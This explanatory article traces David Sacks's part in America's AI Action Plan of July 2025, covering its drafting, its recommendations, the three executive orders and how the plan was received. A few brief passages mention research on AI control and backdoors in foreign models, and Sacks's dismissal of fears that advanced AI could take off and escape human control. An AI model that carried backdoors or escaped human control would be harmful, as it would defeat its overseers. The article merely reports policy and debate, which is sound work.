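# David Sacks and America's AI Action Plan of July 2025

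## How the plan was commissioned and who wrote it, January to July 2025

America's AI Action Plan is a policy document that the White House published on July 23, 2025, six months into Donald Trump's second term as president. Its full title is "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". It recommends more than 90 actions for federal agencies to speed up the development and use of artificial intelligence, make data centres easier to build, and get other countries to use American technology. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that the plan does not bind the agencies, unlike the three executive orders Trump signed with it.

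Three officials signed the plan: Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, in his second role as national security adviser; and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The drafting history, which the main staff drafter has described at length, suggests that most of the credit belongs to people other than Sacks, although several accounts give it to him.

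Sacks came to government from venture capital. Michigan Public (2025) counts him, with Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, among the "PayPal Mafia", a group of former PayPal executives who became powerful in Silicon Valley. He also co-hosts the podcast *All-In*. He was Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, which the press shortened to "AI czar", from January 2025 until late March 2026, though Fortune (2026) reported that he was still attending White House briefings on AI two months later. He served as a "special government employee", a legal category for temporary staff who work no more than 130 days in any 365, so he had fewer days to give to a long document than full-time staff did.

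### The order of January 23

Joe Biden had set the previous federal policy in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. (An executive order is a signed instruction from the president to federal agencies, binding on them but not a statute.) Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which dealt with what agencies had done under Biden's order and is easily mistaken for the revocation itself. The Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains the text of that order. It required officials to review all of those actions, and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of American "global AI dominance". It also gave the budget office 60 days to revise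 two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

Section 4 of the order gave three officials 180 days, until July 22, to develop the plan and submit it to the president. They were his chief aide on science and technology (Kratsios), his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency (Sacks), and his national security adviser (Mike Waltz). The order named only their offices, so when Rubio replaced Waltz in May, he inherited Waltz's share of the work, which was well under way.

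The order let the science adviser and the national security adviser decide which departments should take part, but gave Sacks's office no say. Kratsios recalled in CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025) that Trump's team had argued during the transition over whether another AI strategy was the right way to break with Biden. They settled on a list of actions for agencies to take.

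### Drafting and clearing the text

OSTP is a small policy office that controls no significant budget. Dean Ball, who did most of the drafting there, said it had 25 or 30 staff when he left. Ball had written a newsletter on AI policy, and shortly after the November 2024 election he published a list of proposals for the incoming administration. The list led, through mutual contacts, to a conversation with Kratsios and a job offer. Ball started in mid-April 2025 and resigned in August, as Dille reported for the trade publication MeriTalk.

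His fullest account is an interview, Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. He said that on "day two or three" of the administration, OSTP received the lead role in writing the plan. He was not there at the time and was repeating what colleagues had told him, but nothing in the other accounts contradicts it.

OSTP began by asking the public for ideas. In April the White House (2025) published more than 10,000 responses, from companies, universities, state and tribal governments and private citizens. Ball found a small share of them extremely useful, particularly specific proposals about power for data centres. Others, including some from dairy farmers, raised matters he had never considered. He wanted a section on agriculture but dropped it because he was confident in too few recommendations.

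By late April, two or three weeks after Ball arrived, the draft was about 75% of the way to the published text. That is very fast for a national strategy, probably because Ball brought a good part of the plan with him. He told Statecraft that he had done most of the underlying research before he joined the White House. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, he said that notes he had made in February, in connection with the public request for comments, were already "pretty close". What OSTP had in writing between January and mid-April, beyond the public comments, is not on record.

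Getting agreement from the agencies took the remaining two and a half months. Normally, the White House works through shared drafts with every department that has a stake in the subject, which officials call the interagency process. Ball could do it differently because the plan only makes recommendations and never uses "shall", the word that would make them commands. The plan consists of several dozen objectives, each with a paragraph of explanation and a handful of recommended actions, and he sent each agency only the objectives that involved its work. If one of an objective's five recommendations named an agency, that agency received all five and could see what the other agencies would be doing. The Commerce Department, which appears throughout the plan, saw nearly all of it.

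Ball estimated that this came to between 20 and 40 separate reviews running in parallel. White House offices had the complete text about a month before release and could comment on any of it. The departments saw the full text only at the last minute, and even then he asked them to approve only their own parts. He said he did this because full circulation would have invited leaks, delay and comments from officials with no particular knowledge of the passage in question, and he thought some of the better ideas would have been lost. He also had a language model play sceptical agency lawyers so that he could prepare for their objections, though he said that no AI system wrote, edited or saw the text before release.

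In Washington, the person who keeps the master copy of a document "holds the pen". Agencies send in comments that contradict one another, and that person decides which version goes in. Ball kept the master copy of the plan and merged everyone's Word files by hand, because records law keeps White House staff off shared online documents. He said on *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025) that every agency would ideally have liked a mention in every bullet point, and that it fell to him to settle those turf disputes. He cleared his unusual procedure with people above him, though, and a cabinet secretary who disliked a decision could always have gone over his head.

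In late May Rubio reorganised the National Security Council, the White House staff for foreign and defence policy, which usually takes the lead over OSTP on technology. Much of the technology work the two had shared passed to OSTP by default, and anything connected with AI went to Ball, including draft executive orders that agencies had yet to review. Ball thought the change gave OSTP more standing within the White House but less in its dealings with the departments, because it had lost a powerful ally. The draft plan had taken shape a month earlier, so the reorganisation can have had little effect on its basic design, but it mattered for the approvals and the executive orders.

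### What Sacks contributed to the plan

The evidence for claims about Sacks's role varies widely in quality. Some claims are documented in a signed text or a participant's on-record words. Others are reported by journalists citing unnamed sources. The rest are inferred from job titles, timing or resemblance.

Sacks's commission to produce the plan and his signature on it are documented. On release day, *America's AI Action Plan*, a post in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, presented the plan as "authored by" Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio. Rubio became national security adviser after most of the text existed, so being listed there is little evidence of having drafted it. In his release statement, quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), Sacks said that Trump "directed us to produce this Action Plan", claiming only a shared assignment.

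Other sources went further in crediting Sacks. The law firm Mintz, in *AI.gov Inadvertent Disclosure Reveals President's Plan*, published in June before the plan was released, twice called him the plan's "lead architect" without offering evidence. Steakin (2025), in *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China*, wrote for ABC News that Sacks and OSTP had developed the plan, naming Sacks first. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of corporate influence in government, lists "co-authoring" the plan among his main achievements and treats a warning in its text as his personal statement. None of these sources cites a draft, a memo or a witness, so their claims about who wrote the plan count as inferred. Sacks's title and signature would be enough to explain them.

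Ball's account and a congressional briefing paper support the other side. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) states that OSTP led the plan's development, but it is weaker support than it looks, because its footnote for that sentence cites OSTP's own web page and the committee's only witness that day was Kratsios. Ball is the better source, though he had an interest in the matter, since he was talking about his own best-known work. He has also described his part more modestly over time. In 2025 he said he had held the pen for the "vast majority" of the process but was not the sole author. By March 2026, speaking to Thompson in *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology*, he said he had played "a role", along with many others. Still, his interviews agree with one another on dates and procedure, and Kratsios publicly thanked him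 for his "tremendous work" on the plan.

Ball's account does not rule out that Sacks helped shape the text. Ball described no passage that Sacks wrote, changed or blocked, but he also told Frazier and colleagues that he could not repeat what other people had said in internal discussions. Sacks could have commented on the full text along with the rest of the White House. He may also have had a channel into OSTP through Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser on AI who worked closely with him and held his post there, according to Dille. It is documented that OSTP wrote the plan and that Sacks approved it. He probably also helped to set its direction, but that is an inference, and the record does not show whether he influenced any particular sentence.

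The best public sample of Sacks's views from the drafting period is a talk he gave on June 10, 2025 at the AWS Summit, a conference held by Amazon's cloud computing business. According to Mintz's report, Sacks said that private companies do the innovating in America and that government should enable them. He said China was only three to six months behind, called for a rapid build-up of AI infrastructure, and warned that American reluctance to sell would push other countries towards China. Parts of the talk resemble the published plan, which has one pillar on innovation, one on infrastructure and one on diplomacy and security, and treats exports to allies as a strategic aim.

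The match between Sacks's remarks and the plan is weak evidence that he influenced it. Most of the text had existed for six weeks when he spoke, so he may have been describing a draft that others had written. He and the drafters were also working from the same instructions, which would tend to make them sound alike. Sacks traced the goal of winning the AI race to a directive Trump gave in his first week, and he borrowed the line about America as the partner of choice from Vice President JD Vance.

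The speech and the plan differ on export policy. Sacks spoke at the summit against heavy controls on chip exports and worried that fear might "overtake opportunity". The plan calls for stricter enforcement of those controls, and for new ones on components of chipmaking machines. The two don't flatly contradict each other. Ball pointed out to Statecraft that the plan takes no position on which chips the rules should cover, and asks only that the government enforce whatever rules it has. That wording would suit people who wanted looser limits as well as those who wanted tighter ones. It could be a compromise that Sacks helped reach, but no participant has said so.

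### His part in the three executive orders

The evidence is better for at least one of the executive orders, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," which requires agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. On the day of the signing, O'Brien and Swenson (2025) noted in *Trump's 'AI Action Plan' to mix tech industry wishlist* that Sacks had been complaining about "woke AI" for more than a year. Much of the anger went back to February 2024, when Google's image generator produced pictures of Black and Asian founding fathers. A separate story from Michigan Public (2025) described policy against such episodes as a focus for both Sacks and Krishnan.

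Six days before the signing, *White House Prepares Executive Order Targeting 'Woke AI'* (Ramkumar and Linskey, 2025) called the two men "the architects" of the order, citing people familiar with the matter. Sacks later gave firmer evidence of his own role. He wrote on X that when asked how to define "woke", he had answered that "there's only one person to call: Chris Rufo", a conservative activist known for his campaigns against diversity programmes. Rufo replied that he had helped with the definition and with identifying such ideas in the written principles that govern AI models. Both posts appear in *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (The Star, 2025). They document that Sacks was consulted on the order's central term and brought in an outsider to define it. His phrasing also implies that the people who consulted him, whom he identified only as "they", had the draft.

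OSTP ran the formal interagency process for all three orders, and Ball worked on them. In the conversation with Frazier and colleagues, Rozenshtein remarked that the "woke AI" order seemed to have two authors, one for the combative preamble and another for the restrained rules that followed. Ball partly agreed. He said the discussions had always been about what the government could properly do, which was to set terms for its own purchases and ask companies to be open about how they steer their models. Nobody involved has confirmed that Sacks and Rufo wrote the preamble and OSTP wrote the rules. Ball also shared the worry about political bias, which he called part of his reason for entering AI policy.

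Kratsios is the one on record as claiming the idea behind the order on exports. He traced the idea of selling American chips, models and applications as one package to Trump's first term, when he travelled the world trying to talk governments out of buying telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and had no comparable American offer to make them. Ramkumar and Linskey reported that Sacks and Krishnan had led a push to speed up sales of Nvidia's advanced chips to countries such as the United Arab Emirates. That aim is close to the order's, and it would be odd if they had taken no interest in the order, but it is only an inference that they helped write it.

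The record does not show whether either man worked on the data centre order. Ball has said that he and his colleagues chose to have it emphasise private land more, and federal land less, than the Biden order it replaced. Sacks publicly praised data centre investment that summer, but that is not evidence that he worked on the permitting rules.

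## What the plan and its three executive orders say

The plan starts from the premise that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It divides 30 objectives among three pillars on innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. Many of the recommended actions name a lead agency, and most rely on powers the agency already has. The Treasury, for instance, would issue guidance on an existing section of the tax code so that employers could reimburse workers tax-free for AI training.

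### Legal force

The plan is a set of recommendations. Congress never voted on it, and the president is not among the signatories of the published text. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies, marks it as "enacted", which is misleading. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler called the plan "not self-executing", meaning that nothing in it takes effect until an agency acts. Someone in government would still have to issue rules even for the entries worded as commands, such as one that would "mandate" that agencies give language models to employees who could use them and another that would "require" safeguards on orders of synthetic DNA. Steidler, in *Five Things to Know from Today's White House AI Action Plan*, noted that the plan does not call for large federal appropriations.

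The three executive orders bind the agencies, often with deadlines, on three of the plan's subjects: data centre permits, exports, and the government's own purchases of language models. Each order applies only as far as existing law and available funds allow, and a later president can revoke it. None creates a right that anyone could enforce in court, so a company could not sue because the Commerce Department missed a deadline.

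All three orders assign tasks to the director of OSTP. Neither the orders nor the plan's recommended actions mention Sacks's office, so any influence he had over carrying them out would have to come from his standing with Trump and other officials.

### Federal rules and state AI laws

The plan's first objective is to cut regulation. OSTP would ask businesses and the public which federal rules hold AI back, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) would work with every agency to revise or repeal those that "unnecessarily hinder" it. The review also covers guidance, memoranda and policy statements, but this part of the plan doesn't name any rules to repeal.

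The proposal on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is more unusual because it covers finished cases. It calls for a review of every investigation the FTC opened under the previous administration, and of all the agency's final orders, injunctions and consent decrees, which are settlements that bind a company. The plan says the government should try to change any of these that "unduly burden AI innovation", or have them set aside. A company that settled with the FTC years ago could therefore have its obligations eased. The plan does not say how to judge whether a burden is undue.

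Under the plan, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its AI Risk Management Framework, a 2023 guide to identifying and reducing the risks of AI systems. Companies follow the framework voluntarily, so the edit would not lift any legal duty.

The plan recommends tying some federal funding to states' AI rules. The Office of Management and Budget would work with agencies that run AI-related discretionary funding programmes, in which the agency has some freedom to choose who gets the money. The agencies would consider each state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make it less effective. The Federal Communications Commission would also examine whether state AI rules interfere with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934. The plan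 also says the federal government should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. It gives no examples of prudent or burdensome laws, so agencies would have to decide for themselves which laws are which.

This is much weaker than the moratorium on state AI laws that Congress had just considered. The House of Representatives had put a ten-year moratorium into Trump's budget bill. Republicans were using reconciliation, a budget procedure that bars provisions mainly about other policy, so Senator Ted Cruz turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money, according to *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*, a post by Covington lawyers on Inside Privacy. The final version would have lasted five years and applied only to states that wanted part of $500 million in new funding, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations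 safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). But Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who led the opposition, maintained in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that the revised wording still tied $42 billion of broadband money to the moratorium.

Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general also opposed the moratorium. Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican critic, reached a compromise that would have exempted certain state laws, but it collapsed. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

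The Senate's version of the moratorium and the plan both work through federal funding, and under either one a state could keep its AI law by giving up the money. The moratorium would have been a fixed-term statute that applied to one source of federal funding. Under the plan, each agency could act only within the discretion Congress had already given it over its own programmes.

Trump went further than the plan when he launched it later on July 23, at a Washington summit that he thanked Sacks for organising (Roll Call, *Donald Trump Delivers an AI Policy Speech and Signs Executive Orders*, 2025). He said, "We need one common-sense federal standard that supersedes all states" (Michigan Public, *Trump says fewer regulations needed to win the AI race*, 2025). Replacing state law with federal law in this way, known as preemption, would ordinarily take an act of Congress, and the plan doesn't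 propose one. Trump still wanted some rules, and called for "good regulation" in the same speech. He also said that AI developers could not be expected to negotiate contracts for all the material their models learn from, while the plan makes no recommendation on copyright.

### Data centres, power and workers

The infrastructure pillar begins by claiming that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid. The plan recommends faster permits and the use of federal land for data centres. Executive Order 14318, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), directed federal agencies to do much of this.

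The order covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new electricity supply for AI work, roughly the average use of 80,000 American homes. It also covers what they depend on, including power lines, gas pipelines, chips, networking equipment and power plants that run on gas, coal, nuclear or geothermal energy. Wind and solar power are not on the list. A project qualifies for help if it meets any one of four conditions:

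- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending
- it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand
- it protects national security
- the secretary of defence, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

The order covers only data centres above 100 megawatts, and all of these qualify on size alone. The $500 million threshold matters mainly for suppliers' projects, such as a turbine factory or a new transmission line. A secretary can also designate a supplier's project that meets neither threshold, and the order sets no criteria for doing so.

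Much of the help concerns the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions. An agency can skip the detailed study if the action falls under a "categorical exclusion", a class of actions that normally have no significant effect. The order gave agencies ten days to identify existing exclusions that could speed up qualifying projects, and called for new ones. It also presumes that federal aid worth less than half of a project's cost does not give the government substantial control over the project, so a $400 million federal loan for a $1 billion data centre would not normally trigger a study by itself.

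The Environmental Protection Agency must change its rules under the clean air, clean water and toxic waste laws to speed up permits, and find polluted former industrial sites that developers could reuse. The Army, which handles permits for building in wetlands and streams, had 180 days to work out whether qualifying projects need their own standard nationwide permit. The Interior and Energy departments must offer sites on federal land, and the Defense Department may lease land on military bases. The Commerce Department must launch an initiative to support qualifying projects, which could provide loans, grants and tax incentives. The order also revoked Biden's order on AI infrastructure, signed on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office.

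The plan deals with the wider electricity grid only through recommendations. It proposes preventing the early closure of important power plants, drawing on backup power during peak demand and getting more out of existing lines. Large users would find ways to manage their consumption when the grid is under strain. For new supply, the plan favours "dispatchable" sources, which operators can turn up as needed, and newer technologies such as enhanced geothermal and nuclear fusion. These proposals are vaguer than is usual for the plan, as none of its four actions on the grid names an agency to carry it out.

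Construction also needs electricians and heating and cooling specialists. The Labor and Commerce departments would identify the occupations in shortest supply, and several agencies would support apprenticeships and other training designed with employers. The plan is less consistent about workers whose jobs AI might take. Its introduction promises that AI will help Americans by complementing their work, "not replacing it", but a later objective recommends rapid retraining for people who lose jobs to AI and a research hub in the Labor Department to study the effects. The drafters presumably thought some displacement was likely enough to prepare for.

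### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The plan encourages such models because start-ups can build on them without depending on one supplier, and businesses and governments can use them on sensitive data that they cannot send to an outside company. It also says that academic researchers often need a model's weights to run rigorous experiments. Open models could have strategic value too, according to the plan, because they could become global standards in parts of business and research, and it calls for those models to be American and founded on "American values". Developers would still decide whether to make their models open or closed.

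Most of the recommended actions concern access to computing power, since the right to modify a model is of limited use to someone who cannot afford to run it. Buying computing on a large scale often requires a long-term contract with one of the biggest cloud providers, and few universities and start-ups can afford one. The plan recommends a financial market in computing like those for commodities. A university could buy a week of computing at the current price on a spot market, or use a forward market to agree a price now for computing it will need next year. The government would also expand the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives researchers access to companies' computers, models and data.

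The only action directly about open models would have the Commerce Department bring interested parties together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them. The plan proposes no subsidy for training an open model and no limit on releasing one.

### Exports and export controls

The plan proposes selling the whole American AI "stack", from chips to applications, to any country willing to join an American-led alliance. Executive Order 14320, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), set up the programme. *Promoting the Stack*, an explainer from the policy institute IAPS, matches the order to the plan's single recommendation on the subject.

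Imagine that an American chip designer, a cloud company, a model developer and a maker of hospital software want to sell an AI system to Kenya. Their proposal would go through these steps:

1. The Commerce Department sets up the American AI Exports Program, for which the order gave it 90 days, until October 21, 2025, and publishes a call for proposals.
2. The four companies form a consortium and apply within 90 days of the call. Their package must include computing hardware with storage, cloud services and networking; systems for preparing data; AI models; security measures; and applications for particular uses. The chip designer could not apply with chips alone.
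3. The proposal names Kenya as the target, explains who will build, own and operate the data centres, and lists the federal help that the companies want. It must also state how much of the hardware comes from American factories, although the order sets no minimum.
4. The secretary of commerce evaluates the proposal in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments and OSTP. If it succeeds, it becomes a "priority AI export package".
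5. A group of agencies that the secretary of state chairs coordinates the financing. The consortium gets priority access to tools such as loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, feasibility studies and insurance against political risk.

The order sets no budget for the programme and does not say how Commerce should choose between rival packages. A selected package must still comply with all existing export controls, so a chip that needed a licence for Kenya before would still need one.

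The plan's other export proposals are meant to keep technology away from rivals, mostly by better enforcing existing rules. Commerce, OSTP and the National Security Council would "explore" using features on advanced chips to verify that the chips are not in "countries of concern". TimesLIVE's *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025) noted that bills on the subject were already before Congress, and that neither the bills nor the plan settled how the technology would work or what it would cost. Commerce would also work with intelligence officials to trace diverted chips. It would increase checks on buyers in high-risk countries, especially where it has no export control officer.

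The United States and its allies restrict sales of the major machines for making chips but not of many of their components, and the plan proposes that Commerce develop controls on those as well. The new controls would work only if other suppliers did not step in, a practice the plan calls "backfill". If allies did not follow American controls, the government could use tariffs or the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies American export rules to certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology. The plan threatens these penalties against the same allies that its export programme would help to buy American systems.

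### The order on "woke AI"

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), defines two principles that language models must meet before agencies can buy them. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritizes historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means the model does not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", and its developer does not intentionally build partisan judgments into its output.

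The neutrality principle has a large exception, which lets a developer build in ideological judgments if the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order also directed OMB to let companies meet the requirement to be open about these judgments by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. In practice, a company could satisfy much of this principle by publishing how it steers its model. The truth-seeking principle has no equivalent exception, but the order sets no test for it.

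OMB had 120 days, until November 20, 2025, to issue guidance. After that, agencies must write the principles into new contracts and, where practicable, into existing ones. If a company breaks the terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable period, the agency can end the contract and charge the company the cost of removing the model.

The order does not regulate what companies sell to anyone else, and its preamble says that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" how AI models work in the private market. OMB can also make exceptions for national security systems. The binding rule applies only to models that generate language, although the preamble's opening example is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. OMB's guidance would set out what agencies should consider before applying the principles to other kinds of AI.

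### Safety provisions

Although the plan emphasises deregulation, it also addresses the risks of advanced AI, mostly as national security problems. It acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular answer, and that this makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the military's research funder, would lead a programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), AI control systems, and robustness against deliberate attempts to make a model fail. Government agencies and academics would also organise a hackathon in which university researchers test AI systems for weaknesses.

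The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, would do much of the testing. It would evaluate the most capable American models for their potential to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The plan argues that American models are currently ahead, so their dangers indicate what adversaries will have later. CAISI would also check foreign models for backdoors and other malicious behaviour, and assess Chinese ones for censorship and Communist Party talking points. It would evaluate American models "in partnership" with their developers. The plan doesn't propose requiring companies to submit a model for testing, or delaying its release if the results are bad.

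The biosecurity proposal is firmer. Laboratories can buy custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers, and someone could order parts of a dangerous pathogen this way. Suppliers can screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with those of known threats, and they can also verify who the customer is. The plan recommends requiring every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that do both, and enforcing this rather than relying on voluntary assurances. OSTP would also bring suppliers and government together to devise a way of sharing data, so that a suspicious customer could not simply try another company. The requirement would apply only to institutions with federal funding, so a privately funded laboratory could still order from a supplier that screens nothing.

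## How Sacks argued for the plan and how outsiders received it, July to December 2025

Sacks's promotion of the plan is much better documented than any work he did on its text. He arranged the launch, argued for the plan on his podcast a week later, and defended its outlook on X and in interviews until the end of the year.

### The launch summit

Trump presented the plan at "Winning the AI Race", an event in an auditorium a few blocks from the White House. In the Fortune article *Silicon Valley’s elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump’s AI Action Plan*, Goldman (2025) described it as a live podcast. The hosts sat on white chairs in front of American flags and interviewed Vance, Kratsios and the heads of the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD before several hundred people. Sacks's podcast, *All-In*, hosted the event with the Hill and Valley Forum, a coalition of legislators and technology investors.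 Sacks opened by saying that "the consequences of losing the race are unthinkable".

David Friedberg, another of the podcast's four hosts, put the programme together in ten days. In the All-In episode that followed a week later, *Trump AI Speech & Action Plan, DC Summit Recap, Hot GDP Print*, he said the aim was to dispel the "myth that AI is just here to destroy jobs". So many technology executives had asked to speak that he turned a lot of them away.

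Four months later, The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025) reported that Sacks had first planned for *All-In* to host the event alone. Reporters saw a proposal in which the podcast asked sponsors for $1 million each for access to a private reception and other events at a summit with Trump. Two people with knowledge of the matter said Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, worried that this would look like an official endorsement of the podcast and asked for a co-host. Sacks then went to the organisers of Hill and Valley. Visa and the New York Stock Exchange sponsored the summit for sums the organisers would not disclose. Sacks's spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, said the podcast lost money on it and that "no V.I.P. reception occurred".

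Reporters read the sponsorship proposal, so it is solid evidence. The report of Wiles's intervention comes from two unnamed people, though Hoffman's account of how Hill and Valley joined is consistent with theirs. The proposal and the intervention together suggest that a podcast Sacks helped to run tried to sell access around a presidential policy launch, but neither affects the plan's recommendations. After Hill and Valley joined as co-host, Sacks still treated the launch as the podcast's event, calling it "the all in summit that we just hosted" on the show.

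### Sacks's case for the plan

In the same episode, Sacks compared Trump's speech to John F. Kennedy's declaration of a space race and said the AI race was arguably more important. He argued that AI would reshape the global economy and determine which countries were this century's superpowers. He said the government therefore had to get "red tape" out of inventors' way, support the building of power plants and data centres, and make American technology the global standard. In May, in a remark the Times quoted, he had defined victory as the whole world consolidating around American AI companies.

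The comparison with the space race is weaker than it sounds. Sacks defined winning by market share, which can change from year to year, so the United States could never win permanently the way it did by landing on the moon first. He still expected the race to be the "dominant frame" in AI policy for years.

Sacks added that it mattered how America won, and drew three "nonnegotiables" from Trump's speech. American workers had to be at the centre of the prosperity AI created. Models that the government bought had to be free of ideological bias. And the country had to stop malicious actors from misusing or stealing the technology, while watching for unforeseen risks. On those risks, he reasoned that other countries would have powerful AI anyway, so the United States should lead. He had made a similar point before the launch, calling his position "techno-realism" and comparing stopping technology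 to "ordering the tides to stop", O'Brien and Swenson reported. This argument supports developing AI in America but doesn't settle how cautiously American companies should do it.

Of the three orders, Sacks liked the one on "woke AI" best. He said that people usually find out when their social media posts disappear, but a biased model could be "rewriting history in real time" without its users knowing. He called this direction for AI "Orwellian". When Friedberg asked whether he would extend the rule to private products if he could, Sacks said no, because public procurement and private speech were different. He also called the order "a little bit of a shot across the bow" of Silicon Valley, so he evidently hoped it would influence companies beyond their government contracts. He conceded that the problem had been much bigger six months earlier and seemed to be going away on its own, but said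 the order would make sure it did not "come back from the dead".

Policy specialists doubted that the order could work. In a *Scaling Laws* panel that Frazier and colleagues recorded hours after the release, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, pointed out that officials would first have to define objective truth, and that developers had no reliable way to make a model stick to any definition. Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations found it ironic to protect free speech by drawing up a list of words for NIST to delete. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, noted that the NIST framework does not specifically mention misinformation, so one of the deletions may be unnecessary.

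On August 9, a date given in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), Sacks turned to the people he called "doomers", who fear that advanced AI could escape human control. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces the whole post. By his account, the doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model improves itself, leaves all the others behind and soon becomes a superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the best models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another, and each was developing its own strengths. Five American companies were competing at the frontier, which made it harder for any one of them to join with the state in censorship and control, the bad outcome he thought likeliest. Open models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. People still had to set a model's goals, prompt it heavily and check its output,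 so he considered predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking.)

The economist Tyler Cowen endorsed the post. Its evidence shows that no company had pulled far ahead of the others by August 2025. But take-off forecasts concern what would happen once AI systems could do most AI research themselves, and the post offers little evidence about that. Sacks acknowledged that the situation "could change". His point about prompting and checking described the products on sale that summer, but gave no reason to expect later ones to have the same limits.

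The post is also hard to reconcile with his opening speech at the summit. If cheap open models can do most of what the best ones can, and rivals keep catching up, then being some months behind should be tolerable, and it is not obvious why losing the race would be "unthinkable". Sacks could answer that market share matters more than the quality of the best model, because countries that build on one supplier's technology find it hard to switch. The case for urgency would then depend much more on sales than on how powerful AI becomes.

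By November Sacks had moved from rebutting the doomers to accusing them. In a post reported by Fortune (2025), he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a $1 billion network that he said was funded by billionaires linked to effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and some of its donors fund work on AI risk. Such donors exist, but that doesn't show they caused the distrust. Unions and parents' groups had objected to the plan over jobs, children and electricity, which are not doomers' main concerns.

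### Praise, and from whom

CSET judged early reaction "largely positive", perhaps because the plan adopted so many ideas from the public comments. The day after the launch, the White House published endorsements in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). Most came from companies and trade groups, including Meta, Palantir, Chevron, the National Mining Association and American Beverage. Many stood to gain from cheaper power, faster permits or lighter rules, so their approval is poor evidence of the plan's quality.

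Approval from people worried about AI risk counts for more. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, told Frazier's panel that "a lot of folks from the safety camp" were calling the plan "pretty good", as were people who wanted faster development. She thought the plan dealt well with uncertainty about what the most advanced systems would be able to do. Anthropic, an AI developer that has long warned of catastrophic risks, called the plan's emphasis on misuse and future risks "appropriate and excellent" and singled out the research on interpretability, control and robustness. Stanford HAI's *Inside Trump’s Ambitious AI Action Plan* (2025) welcomed the plan's endorsement of open models as the strongest so far from the federal government.

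In *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, Goldman (2025) had the opposite impression. She called the summit a victory lap for "accelerationists", who want AI developed as fast as possible, and wrote that they had almost entirely displaced the ethics and safety specialists of the Biden years. Both could be right, since Egan was judging the recommendations and Goldman was judging who had influence in Washington. The administration gave safety researchers some of the projects they wanted but seldom included them in its decisions.

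### Industry and the public

On July 22, before anyone outside government had the plan's final text, 95 groups signed a resolution against industry-driven AI policy and called for a "People's AI Action Plan". They included labour unions, parents' groups, environmental justice organisations and privacy advocates, and Fortune (2025) soon put their number above 100. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, helped lead the effort. Its co-director, Amba Kak, expected the plan to come "straight from Big Tech's mouth". She complained that whenever people asked about jobs, air, water or children, the answer was "But what about China?"

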